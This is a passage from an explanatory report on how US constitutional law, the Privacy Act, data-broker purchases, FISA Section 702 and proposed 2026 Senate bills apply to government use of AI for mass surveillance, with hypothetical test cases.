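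A rule that treats new inferences as searches would be hard to limit. If every inference counted, a detective might need a warrant to reread an old case file and notice a connection. A court could avoid this by covering only automated analysis of large populations, but it would have to invent the threshold, which a legislature is better placed to set. Kagan's concern in *Chatrie* about the power that comes from holding records of everyone's movements would help lawyers who want such a rule, but the Court has not adopted one, and *Chatrie* concerned how police acquired the data.

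Cornell law professor Michael Dorf argued in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but he thought Anthropic had sound reasons to seek explicit contract terms rather than rely on that. His view is a reasonable prediction of how the courts could rule, but the Pentagon presented the point as settled.

### People watched for their views

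The First Amendment protects speech, religion and association, so it matters most when officials watch people because of their beliefs. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to reveal its members, who risked losing their jobs or being attacked. In 2021 it struck down California's demand that charities routinely report their major donors, because the state collected huge numbers of names but rarely used them in investigations. That ruling is the closest First Amendment law comes to a rule against bulk collection. Both cases, however, involved governments that forced organisations to disclose their supporters, whereas an agency can work out a mosque's membership from phone locations without asking the mosque for anything.

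People who learn that the government is watching them may still be unable to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Vietnam-era protesters could not sue over the Army's files on them merely because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. In 2015, a federal appeals court let Muslims in New Jersey sue New York's police department for monitoring their mosques, shops and student groups, because they alleged that police had singled them out for their religion, which is a harm in itself.

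Existing law protects people most strongly once officials punish them. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment by arresting and trying to deport noncitizen students and scholars over their pro-Palestinian speech. Trial evidence showed that Homeland Security analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, most from a website that profiles activists, and written reports on some of those people. Young's ruling concerned the arrests and deportations but set no general rule against compiling such reports.

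Officials can also describe a political group as a security threat. National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump issued in 2025 to combat domestic terrorism, calls for investigations of organisations and funders that support views such as anti-capitalism, according to Just Security. An investigator could cite the memorandum as a reason to open a file, and the subject might not find out for years.

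### The Privacy Act and merged databases

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate, partly because it feared that federal computers would combine everyone's records. The act requires agencies to announce the databases they keep on people, to hold only information that is relevant and necessary, and to let people see and correct their records. An agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. It also may not keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity.

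A sentence in a resident's file about attending two protests is exactly the kind of record this last rule covers. An agency could still defend it by pointing to a criminal investigation, and it has other ways around the act:

- Officials may share records with colleagues in the same agency who need them for their duties.
- An agency may share records outside for a "routine use" that is compatible with the reason it collected them, and it can create new routine uses by publishing a notice.
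- The act protects only citizens and permanent residents.
- It applies to databases from which an agency retrieves records by name or another personal identifier. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that merely being able to do so is not enough.

That last condition suits paper files and older databases better than AI. An agency that files a summary under each resident's name is covered, but one that keeps a mass of unsorted text and asks a model which groups oppose the mayor could argue that it isn't covered because it never retrieves anything by name, even if the answer contains names. A 1988 amendment requires agencies to sign written agreements before matching certain databases, mainly to check who qualifies for benefits, and to verify the results before cutting off anyone's benefits. The amendment exempts much of the matching done for law enforcement and counterintelligence.

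The act faced a major test in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another. Unions sued to keep the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, out of Social Security records. In April Judge Ellen Hollander blocked most of DOGE's access, finding that it had not shown why it needed so many people's records and calling its work a "fishing expedition". The Supreme Court let the access resume in June while the case continued. In January 2026 the government admitted to the court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

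A second lawsuit, by the League of Women Voters and others, concerns a true merger of databases. Homeland Security had linked its system for checking immigration status to Social Security records so that states could check voters' citizenship in bulk. In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan doubted that the changes were lawful but declined to suspend them while the case proceeded, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm.

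Tax records have had stronger protection because a separate statute makes them confidential and lists the conditions for sharing them. ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing in November 2025, finding that it probably broke that statute. Another judge had earlier refused to block the agreement between the two agencies, because the law allows some sharing for criminal investigations. This suggests that detailed rules for a particular kind of record restrain agencies better than the Privacy Act, which has broad exceptions.

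### How much of the Pentagon's claim holds

Whether mass surveillance is "already illegal" depends on which practice the phrase refers to.

| Practice | Position under US law |
|---|---|
| Intercepting Americans' calls without a court order | Illegal, with limited exceptions |
| Forcing a company to hand over phone locations without a warrant | Generally illegal, except in emergencies |
| Buying the same locations from a broker | Unsettled, though agencies treat it as legal |
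| Using AI to analyse records an agency lawfully holds | No general ban |
| Keeping federal files on lawful protest | Illegal unless an exception applies, such as authorised law enforcement |
| Punishing people for their opinions | Illegal |

Michael also relied on Pentagon policy, which fills few of these gaps. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, authorises the department to collect foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. A president can amend the order without Congress. The settled rules would stop the agency in the imagined city from tapping phones, demanding location records without a warrant or jailing residents for their politics. But if the agency bought those records and could link its files to an authorised investigation, no settled rule would clearly stop it from using AI to write a paragraph about every resident.

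## How do bought data and foreign-intelligence databases escape the warrant rule?

Since *Chatrie*, an agency that demands people's phone locations from a company has generally needed a warrant. But it can still get much the same information without one. It can buy records from data brokers, which requires no court order, "just a procurement contract", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* put it. It can also search messages that intelligence agencies collected while spying on foreigners. Congress has never specifically authorised or banned the purchases. It authorised the foreign-intelligence collection in Section 702 of FISA, which lapsed in June 2026, but the collection continues.

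### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose a nurse in the imagined city checks a weather app at a bus stop at 7:40 a.m. She lets the app use her location for a local forecast. To fill its advertising space, the app sends her phone's identifier, model and coordinates, along with the time, to an exchange that auctions the space. The winning bidder shows her an advertisement, but the losing bidders also receive her coordinates, and some keep them. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused a broker called Mobilewalla of keeping data from auctions it had lost.

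The broker merges the nurse's record with records from other apps until it has hundreds of location points a week for her phone. It sells them to a contractor, which loads them into a searchable map and sells subscriptions to agencies. An official draws a box around a clinic on the map, notices a phone that arrives five mornings a week, and follows it to the nurse's flat.

Some apps contain a broker's own code, which sends the phone's location directly to the broker instead of through the auction. According to Just Security, Motherboard revealed in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories and the contents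 of some messages.

Brokers can also give the government a way around the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act generally forbids phone and email companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them pass records other than message contents to private buyers. It does not cover most brokers or weather apps, which now hold similar records, because Congress wrote it before anyone traded this kind of data.

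### Is a purchase a search?

The government argues that *Carpenter* restricts what agencies can force companies to hand over, and that brokers sell their data voluntarily. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. Older cases give this some support. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not conducted a search, because he had done only what any customer could do.

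The obvious reply is that the magazines belonged to the shop, whereas the broker is selling a record of the nurse's life. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. Paying the clerk would probably not have strengthened the police's case. But the comparison with the hotel works only if the nurse still has a privacy interest in records that a company holds.

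*Chatrie* makes it easier to argue that a phone user keeps her Fourth Amendment protection when the government buys her location data from a broker. The government can no longer rely on her having tapped "allow", an argument the Court rejected for Google's users, or on having bought only a couple of hours of her movements. It can still argue that the broker sold the data willingly and that a hedge fund could have bought the same file. The Court did not rule on purchases. A lower court could reasonably extend *Chatrie* to them, but only if someone brings a case, and people seldom find out that an agency has bought their records.

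### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own rules

The constitutional question remains open, and the executive branch mostly writes its own rules for buying intelligence data. Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, requires agencies to use the least intrusive feasible means when they collect information on Americans. If a technique would need a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must first find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Purchases mostly avoid that test. The Defense Department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities counts anything the public can buy as publicly available, and it lets intelligence staff collect publicly available information on Americans if they reasonably believe their mission requires it. The manual forbids them to collect information on Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment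 protects.

In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a joint framework for commercial data, in which they promised extra safeguards for "sensitive" datasets. As Just Security points out, the framework does not list location data as sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or shows the "pattern of life" of more than a minimal number of them. Each agency also chooses which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or requiring written reasons for a search.

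Internal rules can still restrain an agency that takes them seriously. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden's office that it kept American phone locations in a separate database, that staff needed special permission to search it, and that it had given permission five times in two and a half years. But the agency could relax this policy without asking Congress or a court.

The same executive order governs most electronic surveillance that the agencies conduct outside the United States, and no court approves that surveillance in advance. The agencies can end up collecting an American's email if it travels through a foreign cable. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argued that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans whose communications are collected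 this way.

### How Section 702 works

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 because much of the world's internet traffic runs through American companies. Under the original FISA, the government often needed an individual court order to read a foreigner's messages inside the United States, even if both sender and recipient were abroad. Section 702 replaced those orders with a yearly approval of the whole programme.

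Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. It comes with procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The judges decide whether the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but they do not approve individual targets. In February 2025 the court rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because its procedures for protecting Americans' information were too loose, and it approved an amended version in April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

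Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) suspects a shipping agent in Dubai of supplying a weapons programme. An analyst writes down why the agency believes he is a foreigner abroad and likely to have useful information. The government then gives his email address to an American provider, which must hand over his messages. The NSA can also pick his messages out of the traffic on internet cables. If a furniture importer in the imagined city writes to him about a late container, the government gets her emails too, which is called incidental collection. The government may not target him as a pretext for reading her mail, but it may keep the messages it collects by targeting him, including hers.

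The Office of the Director of National Intelligence stresses that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because analysts must justify every target. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The office's report gives no estimate of how many Americans wrote to those targets.

Officials can later search the stored messages for the importer's name or email address. This is a US-person query, and reformers call it a backdoor search because the FBI would need a warrant to get the same emails from her provider. Any query must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 also requires FBI agents to write a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American. The Justice Department must audit each of these searches within 180 days. The FBI used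 7,413 such search terms in 2025, and three other agencies together used 7,724 to search the contents of messages.

Judges disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. The surveillance court has repeatedly ruled that they don't, reasoning that the procedures as a whole protect Americans well enough. In January 2025 a federal district court in New York became the first to rule that the FBI's warrantless searches had violated a defendant's Fourth Amendment rights. An appeals court heard arguments in the case, *United States v. Hasbajrami*, on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

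### Can an AI read the database without running a query?

*Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, argues that AI could make the limits on queries largely irrelevant. She reasons that the special rules for Americans apply when an official searches with an American's name or other identifier. An AI model could instead analyse the entire database, including Americans' messages, and the administration could say that it had never searched for any of them. If an official asked which people in the database were organising against a war, the answer could include the importer even though nobody had typed her name.

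Two surveillance court decisions come closest to an official answer on when automated processing counts as a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a *Texas Law Review* note, pieces them together from heavily redacted opinions. In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that automated "processing" no longer counts as a query. Software may identify, label and organise raw messages under this exemption, but not if it "presents information for human inspection" or itself uses the information in an investigation or analysis. The court accepted the change because it thought that organising messages by machine intrudes very little on privacy until somebody retrieves them. In 2024 it approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive but returns them only when an analyst submits a proper query.

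On this reasoning, the official's request for anti-war organisers would not qualify as mere processing, because a person would see the results. The official would need a foreign-intelligence purpose, a request that was not too broad and a written, factual reason. An AI agent that acted on the messages by itself would also fall outside the exemption. Goitein therefore goes too far in saying that such an analysis could avoid every restriction in current law.

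She is right about the extra protections for Americans. The FBI's approval and audit rules apply when an agent searches for an American, and the official's request names nobody. If the request counts as an ordinary query, it can return the importer's emails without the supervisor's approval that a search for her name would need. The statute also has no exemption for processing, as the note's author acknowledges, so the protection depends on procedures that the agencies write and the court can only review.

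What counts as a query is already in dispute. In 2024 the Justice Department discovered that FBI agents were using an "advanced filter function" to search Section 702 data without the approvals and records that the law requires, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The FBI stopped using that tool. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 a judge of the surveillance court renewed the programme but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to Nextgov's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). The ruling was still secret in early December, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the government wants the exemptions to be. If agencies and judges cannot agree on whether a filter runs queries, they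 will probably also disagree about whether a language model does.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, which forces Congress to reconsider it every few years. Congress let it expire for the first time on 12 June 2026, after the House failed to pass a last-minute extension that month (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026).

Collection continued because court orders in force on that date remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. It also reports that lawmakers and congressional aides say the March approval lasts a year. The Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027. Until then, providers must still comply, they keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold them in contempt for disobeying its orders. In 2008, the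 same court held that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

Without a renewal of Section 702, the government would generally need an order for each target whose messages it wanted to collect in the United States, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government had an estimated 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with nearly 350,000 under Section 702. It could move only a small part of the programme to individual orders, because of the paperwork and because many people with useful information are not foreign agents. On 6 June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

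The midterm elections in November gave supporters of the programme a reason to hurry. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach a renewal to the NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, before the new Congress took office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted Congress to act before then, warning that in 2027 "it's going to be a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal to the NDAA without proper debate.

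On 9 December Ball reported that the White House and Republican leaders wanted the renewal in a package that might combine the NDAA with government funding and a farm bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

If Congress renewed Section 702 for six months, the government could obtain a new one-year certification just before the deadline and continue surveillance for about 18 months in total. Goitein calculates that a one-year extension could allow two years of surveillance, most of what remains of President Trump's term. The extension would also remove the deadline that usually gets surveillance reform onto the floor of Congress.

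### The security case and the reply

Supporters of Section 702 consider it the most valuable surveillance power the country has. The government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on information from the programme (NPR, recounted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Officials credit it with helping to stop terrorist plots, catch spies and document atrocities in Ukraine. In a joint letter in November, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA warned Congress that any delay in restoring Section 702 would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

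Supporters of the programme also defend searching for Americans without a warrant. Adam Klein (2026), a former chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, told the Senate that such searches have only a modest effect on privacy. The programme targets foreigners overseas, and the FBI's database receives only a small fraction of what it collects. As a Lawfare analysis pointed out, a search also gathers nothing new, since the government already has the messages.

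The practical argument against requiring a warrant is that agents may need to search before they have enough evidence to get one. An agent who sees a foreign hacker discussing an American hospital may want to search for the hospital's name to learn whether the hacker got in. The hospital has done nothing wrong, so the agent has no probable cause and could not easily get a warrant. An early lead about a person raises the same problem, because the agent may need the search to learn whether there is any reason to suspect them.

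Reformers reply that most of this evidence concerns the value of watching foreigners, which a warrant rule for Americans' messages would not affect. The 60% figure covers the whole programme and does not show how many items depended on a search for an American, or whether the government could have learned the same thing elsewhere. In 2023 the oversight board reported that agencies had not shown these searches to have "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The advocacy group argues that agents with good reason to suspect an American could usually show probable cause, and that an emergency exception would cover threats too urgent to wait for a judge.

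An exception for people who consent would cover many of the hospital cases, although an agent might not know whom to ask until after the search. Early leads are harder to deal with. A warrant rule would prevent some searches that might have found something, and its supporters should acknowledge that drawback. Public evidence suggests that losing those searches would do much less harm than losing the whole programme, but the government holds most of the examples that could settle the matter.

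Klein's point that the effect on privacy is modest also assumes that agents look up Americans one at a time. AI weakens that assumption. In Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702*, several former officials who regard Section 702 as indispensable cite the government's rapid adoption of AI for surveillance and growing public distrust as reasons this renewal differs from earlier ones.

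### What each remedy would cover

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It would have barred the agency from buying the nurse's location records, but a ban on purchases does not by itself limit what an agency does with files it bought earlier.

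Montana enacted a narrower version in 2025, the first state law of its kind. It bars state and local authorities from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise locations, that they would otherwise need a warrant or similar court process to get. But a state cannot regulate how federal agencies gather information, so ICE and the FBI can still buy the same records about Montana residents.

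A warrant rule for US-person queries would restrict how the government uses messages it already holds. A House amendment to create one failed on a 212 to 212 tie in April 2024. It had exceptions for emergencies, consent and some searches aimed at malicious software. Under such a rule, an agent would need a warrant to search for the importer's name, with or without AI. But if the rule applied only to searches that use an American's identifier, it would not cover the request for anti-war organisers. Congress could close that gap by requiring a warrant for any search meant to find Americans' communications, whatever the search terms. Some earlier reform bills had wording of this kind.

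The Government Surveillance Reform Act would combine a warrant rule for Section 702 with limits on buying data. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it would also protect Americans' communications from warrantless analysis by AI. Whether it does so for messages in the Section 702 database will depend on how broadly the final text defines a search. Another Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant and narrow the range of companies that must assist the government. Congress widened that range in 2024 to include many businesses with access to communications equipment. A clean renewal such as H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 without making any of these changes.

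| Measure | What it restricts | Would it cover AI analysis of data already held? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Agencies' purchases of certain records | Generally not |
| Montana's 2025 law | Purchases by state and local authorities | Generally not |
| Warrant for US-person queries | Searches of Section 702 data for Americans | Yes, if the AI searches for an American; an open-ended request might escape |
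| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Purchases, and searches for Americans | For Section 702 messages, depending on how it defines a search |
| Clean renewal of Section 702 | Nothing new | Only under existing procedures |

The million paragraphs in the imagined city come from bought location records, so a warrant rule for Section 702 would not affect them. A ban on purchases would cut off new records, but if the agency had already bought a year's worth, it could analyze those records again with each new, better model.

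## How would a statute ban AI mass surveillance?

A ban on buying data would leave agencies free to analyse what they already hold, so several senators have proposed restricting the analysis itself. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced one such bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113), in March. Most of its six pages concern weapons, but two sentences deal with surveillance:

- Unless it has "an individualized, articulable legal basis", the Defense Department may not use AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people or groups in the United States, wherever the data came from.
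- The department may never use AI "solely" to do those things to activities that the First Amendment protects, or to the lawful exercise of other rights.

Neither sentence contains the word "surveillance", which helps because the Pentagon does not count analyzing commercial records as surveillance. The Pentagon would find it harder to deny that a paragraph about someone's prayers and hospital visits is a profile.

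### What the words mean

The bill does not define "monitor", "track", "profile" or "target", so a court would give them their ordinary meanings. The list does not include collecting or storing data, so the department could still buy and keep a city's location records, as long as it did not use AI to do any of those four things to people with them.

The phrase "in the United States" bases protection on location, so a French student in Ohio is covered but an American working in Berlin is not. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, describes the clause as a ban on using AI "to spy on Americans", a slightly different group from the people the clause covers.

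"Individualized" means that the reason must concern this particular person, and "articulable" means that an official must be able to put it into words. The US Supreme Court used the second term in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which let police stop and frisk people on the strength of "specific and articulable facts", a lower standard than probable cause. But this is the weakest phrase in Slotkin's bill, which asks for a legal basis and does not mention facts. A court order would qualify. A department lawyer might argue that a general power to do counterintelligence work also qualifies, once an official has applied it to a named person. The bill does not require a judge's approval or a written record, and it does not specify who must state the basis or when.

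The strongest phrase in Slotkin's bill is "regardless of the origin of the data used." The courts have mostly asked how the government acquired information, which is why the warrant rule has not covered records it buys. The bill would apply whether the department bought the records, copied them from a public website or received them from another agency.

The word "solely" weakens the protection for lawful dissent, because an official can avoid the restriction by naming a second purpose. The Pentagon's intelligence manual already has a similar rule. The bill would put it into statute and apply it to all of the department's AI.

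### Four test cases

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, buys the imagined city's year of location records and has an AI model write its million paragraphs. The bill clearly forbids this, because the model is profiling people and the agency has no reason specific to any one of them. The bill might not forbid the agency from using AI to estimate how many phones were at each protest, since a head count does not obviously monitor a group.

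Suppose 5,000 protesters plan to march past an Army recruiting office, and one of them has threatened online to burn it down. The Army uses AI to go through the posts and camera footage of all 5,000. Its purpose is partly security, so the ban on surveillance "solely" to monitor protected activity does not apply, but the other sentence still does. The Army has an individualized reason to look at the protester who made the threat, but not at the other 4,999. Its lawyers could reply that the bill also refers to "groups", and that a threat from one member is a reason to monitor the whole group. The word "individualized" counts against that reading, but Congress could rule it out by requiring a separate reason for each person.

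The bill covers only the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so it would not apply if Homeland Security, the FBI or the CIA did the same work. Nor does it cover ICE, even though ICE plans to monitor social media. The Pentagon could not run the analysis for ICE, because it would still be using AI itself, but the bill does not stop it from giving ICE the records.

Finally, suppose Navy investigators have a court order to follow a sailor suspected of selling ship plans. The order names him and gives the reasons, so the bill lets them use AI to track him. But to find the sailor's face on a city's cameras, the AI has to check every passer-by, and the bill leaves open whether checking a face and discarding it counts as monitoring. The warrant in *Chatrie* raised much the same problem. A statute could deal with it by requiring the immediate deletion of every face that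 doesn't match.

In all these cases, the bill gives the person watched no right to learn about the monitoring, to sue or to have their files deleted, and it sets no penalty for officials. The defence secretary can waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, with notice to Congress, but cannot waive the surveillance ban. This makes the ban firmer on paper, but it also means the bill never requires the department to tell Congress anything about surveillance. A marcher could try to sue under general law on unlawful agency action, but only after finding out about the file, and *Laird v. Tatum* would then require proof of a specific harm. Congress did more in FISA, which made unauthorised electronic surveillance a crime and let its victims sue.

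### Three other bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the much more detailed *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June. It lists what the Pentagon may not do with AI to information about a "United States person" inside the country:

- work out who someone is by linking datasets
- track them or map their routines
- chart their contacts and associations
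- give them a risk or threat score
- keep a dossier or watchlist on them
- pick them out for investigation, unless a federal law expressly authorises it and officials have documented a lawful reason

The agency in the imagined city would break at least three of these rules by matching phones to names, mapping people's days and writing files about them. An official would also struggle to argue that a threat score fell outside the rules. However, the bill takes its definition of a United States person from FISA, and that definition covers citizens and permanent residents but not people on student or work visas. If the agency has only a file of anonymous phones, it cannot tell whom the bill protects without identifying the owners, which is the first thing the bill forbids.

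The bill's exceptions are wider than they look. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, mentions "narrow exceptions for cybersecurity and force protection" (force protection means protecting troops and bases). The bill also exempts counterintelligence and people who consent. For force protection and counterintelligence, the department may use AI "to identify, assess, or warn of" a specific and credible threat. An official could argue that this permits searching a whole city to find out whether anyone there threatens the local base. These exceptions would be much safer if the department needed evidence of the threat before searching.

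The bill may also be too strict in one respect. The exception for activity that federal law authorises appears only in the last item on the list. Read literally, the bill would let Navy investigators with a court order pick the sailor out for investigation but not use AI to track him, unless he also posed a threat that fitted the counterintelligence exception. Gillibrand probably did not intend that, and applying the exception to the whole list would fix it.

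Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act on 8 June, according to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) from his office. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. This adds little where existing law already permits the acquisition, and agencies believe the law lets them buy data. But the restrictions would also apply when the Pentagon gives other federal agencies intelligence or logistical help, and staff could report misuse anonymously.

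The fourth bill came from Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee, respectively. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a one-page summary, describes a ban on "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people reasonably believed to be in the United States. Requiring a warrant is a far clearer test than requiring a legal basis, because a judge has to approve a warrant in advance.

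| Bill | Agencies covered | AI use banned | Exceptions | Reporting | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Defense Department | Monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the US | An individualized, articulable legal basis | None on surveillance | None |
| Gillibrand | Defense Department | Six kinds of analysis of citizens and permanent residents in the US | Cybersecurity, specific threats, consent | Notice to Congress, normally 15 days before a new type of use; annual briefings | None in her office's summary |
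| Schiff | Defense Department, including its help to other agencies | Acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections | Acquisition that those protections allow | Confidential and anonymous channels for staff | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Coons and Reed | Defense Department | Warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of people in the US | A warrant | Annual reports to Congress through 2037 | None in their summary |

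### The clause in the defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass on their own. In March, Schiff was considering adding his bill to the NDAA, the yearly defence bill, because Congress treats it as must-pass (Axios, *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). In June, the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Liang judged that language less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

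Section 1647 of the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), starts with nearly the same four verbs as Slotkin's bill and adds "the collection, querying, or analysis of information". It also applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". But the clause, which does not contain the word "warrant", limits the ban to what is "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution of the United States" and then exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

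Those two phrases remove most of the ban's force. The law on bought location records is unsettled, so the Pentagon would argue that its million paragraphs complied with every applicable law and that the ban therefore did not apply to them. A court could read the exemption more strictly, to cover only activities that some law positively authorises, but nothing in the clause requires that reading.

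The section's scope is also a problem, because its requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI "used in lethal targeting engagements", and it expressly excludes all other systems. An AI model that writes files about residents is neither. A civil liberties lawyer could argue that a prohibition is different from a requirement, and that Congress would hardly ban domestic profiling only when done by systems built to kill people. That argument is reasonable, but the drafters could have made it unnecessary with one sentence. The same limit affects the section's privacy assessments for AI that uses records protected by the Privacy Act.

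The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). According to Liang, this version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous systems and military AI, and leaves more to the department's discretion than the Senate's does. The full House passed its bill on 22 July.

Negotiators then combined the House bill with the Senate committee's. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released the result, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which also contains the year's intelligence authorisation act. Their announcement, *Senate Armed Services Committee Releases NDAA Text* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), did not mention AI or surveillance. Even if the Senate's clause survived word for word, it would probably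 not protect the residents of the imagined city. To protect them, the negotiators would have had to narrow the exemption for lawful activities and extend the ban to systems unrelated to lethal force.

### Purpose, method or scale

The bills differ so much partly because there is no agreed definition of mass surveillance. A drafter can define it by the government's purpose, the government's techniques or the number of people affected.

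A ban on surveillance for a bad purpose targets the abuse that people fear most, such as watching critics because they are critics. It is also the easiest kind of ban to evade, because officials write down their own purposes and usually have more than one. Gillibrand's bill includes such a ban too, forbidding the Pentagon to use AI on public, bought or hacked data for the "primary purpose of circumventing" other legal protections. Proving a violation would require showing what officials mainly had in mind, and an official who sincerely believed that buying the data was legal would not be circumventing anything.

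A list of banned methods is easier to check. An inspector with access to the system's logs can see whether it linked phones to names or assigned scores, without having to determine anyone's intent. But lists go out of date, and they treat a search for one suspect the same as a search of a whole city. They therefore need exceptions for ordinary investigations, and those exceptions tend to grow.

A limit on the number of people analysed would address the "mass" in mass surveillance, but none of the four bills appears to use one. If Congress required a court order whenever an AI search covered more than 1,000 people, an agency could cover almost a million residents without an order by running 1,001 searches of 999 people each. Justice Kagan saw the same weakness in time limits. Congress could apply the limit to the total across a programme's searches, but it would then have to define a programme.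 Small groups, such as a mosque with 300 members, also need protection as much as a city does, but a threshold would leave them exposed.

Slotkin's test, which is whether the government has a reason to look at each person, avoids these problems. It needs no number, since nobody can have an individual reason to suspect each of a million people. It also protects the mosque and lets investigators follow the sailor. The best available draft would probably combine her test with Gillibrand's list as examples, and would require officials to record specific facts about the person before using the AI. Coons and Reed's warrant requirement would be stronger still, but it would stop early inquiries for which officials do not yet have probable cause.

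### Which software, which agencies and for how long

Slotkin, Gillibrand and the Senate committee take their definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans, which includes much older software as well as today's language models. It does not cover human analysts, or a simple map on which an official draws a box around a clinic to see which phones are inside. A bill limited to AI therefore does not restrict some existing surveillance.

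A rule that covered every technology would close that gap and avoid disputes over whether a particular program counts as AI. But it would also disrupt more of what agencies do now, so it would be harder to pass. The argument for focusing on AI is that AI created the new danger by making it possible to read a million files with little human labor. The difference between the two approaches should shrink as agencies build AI into most of their software.

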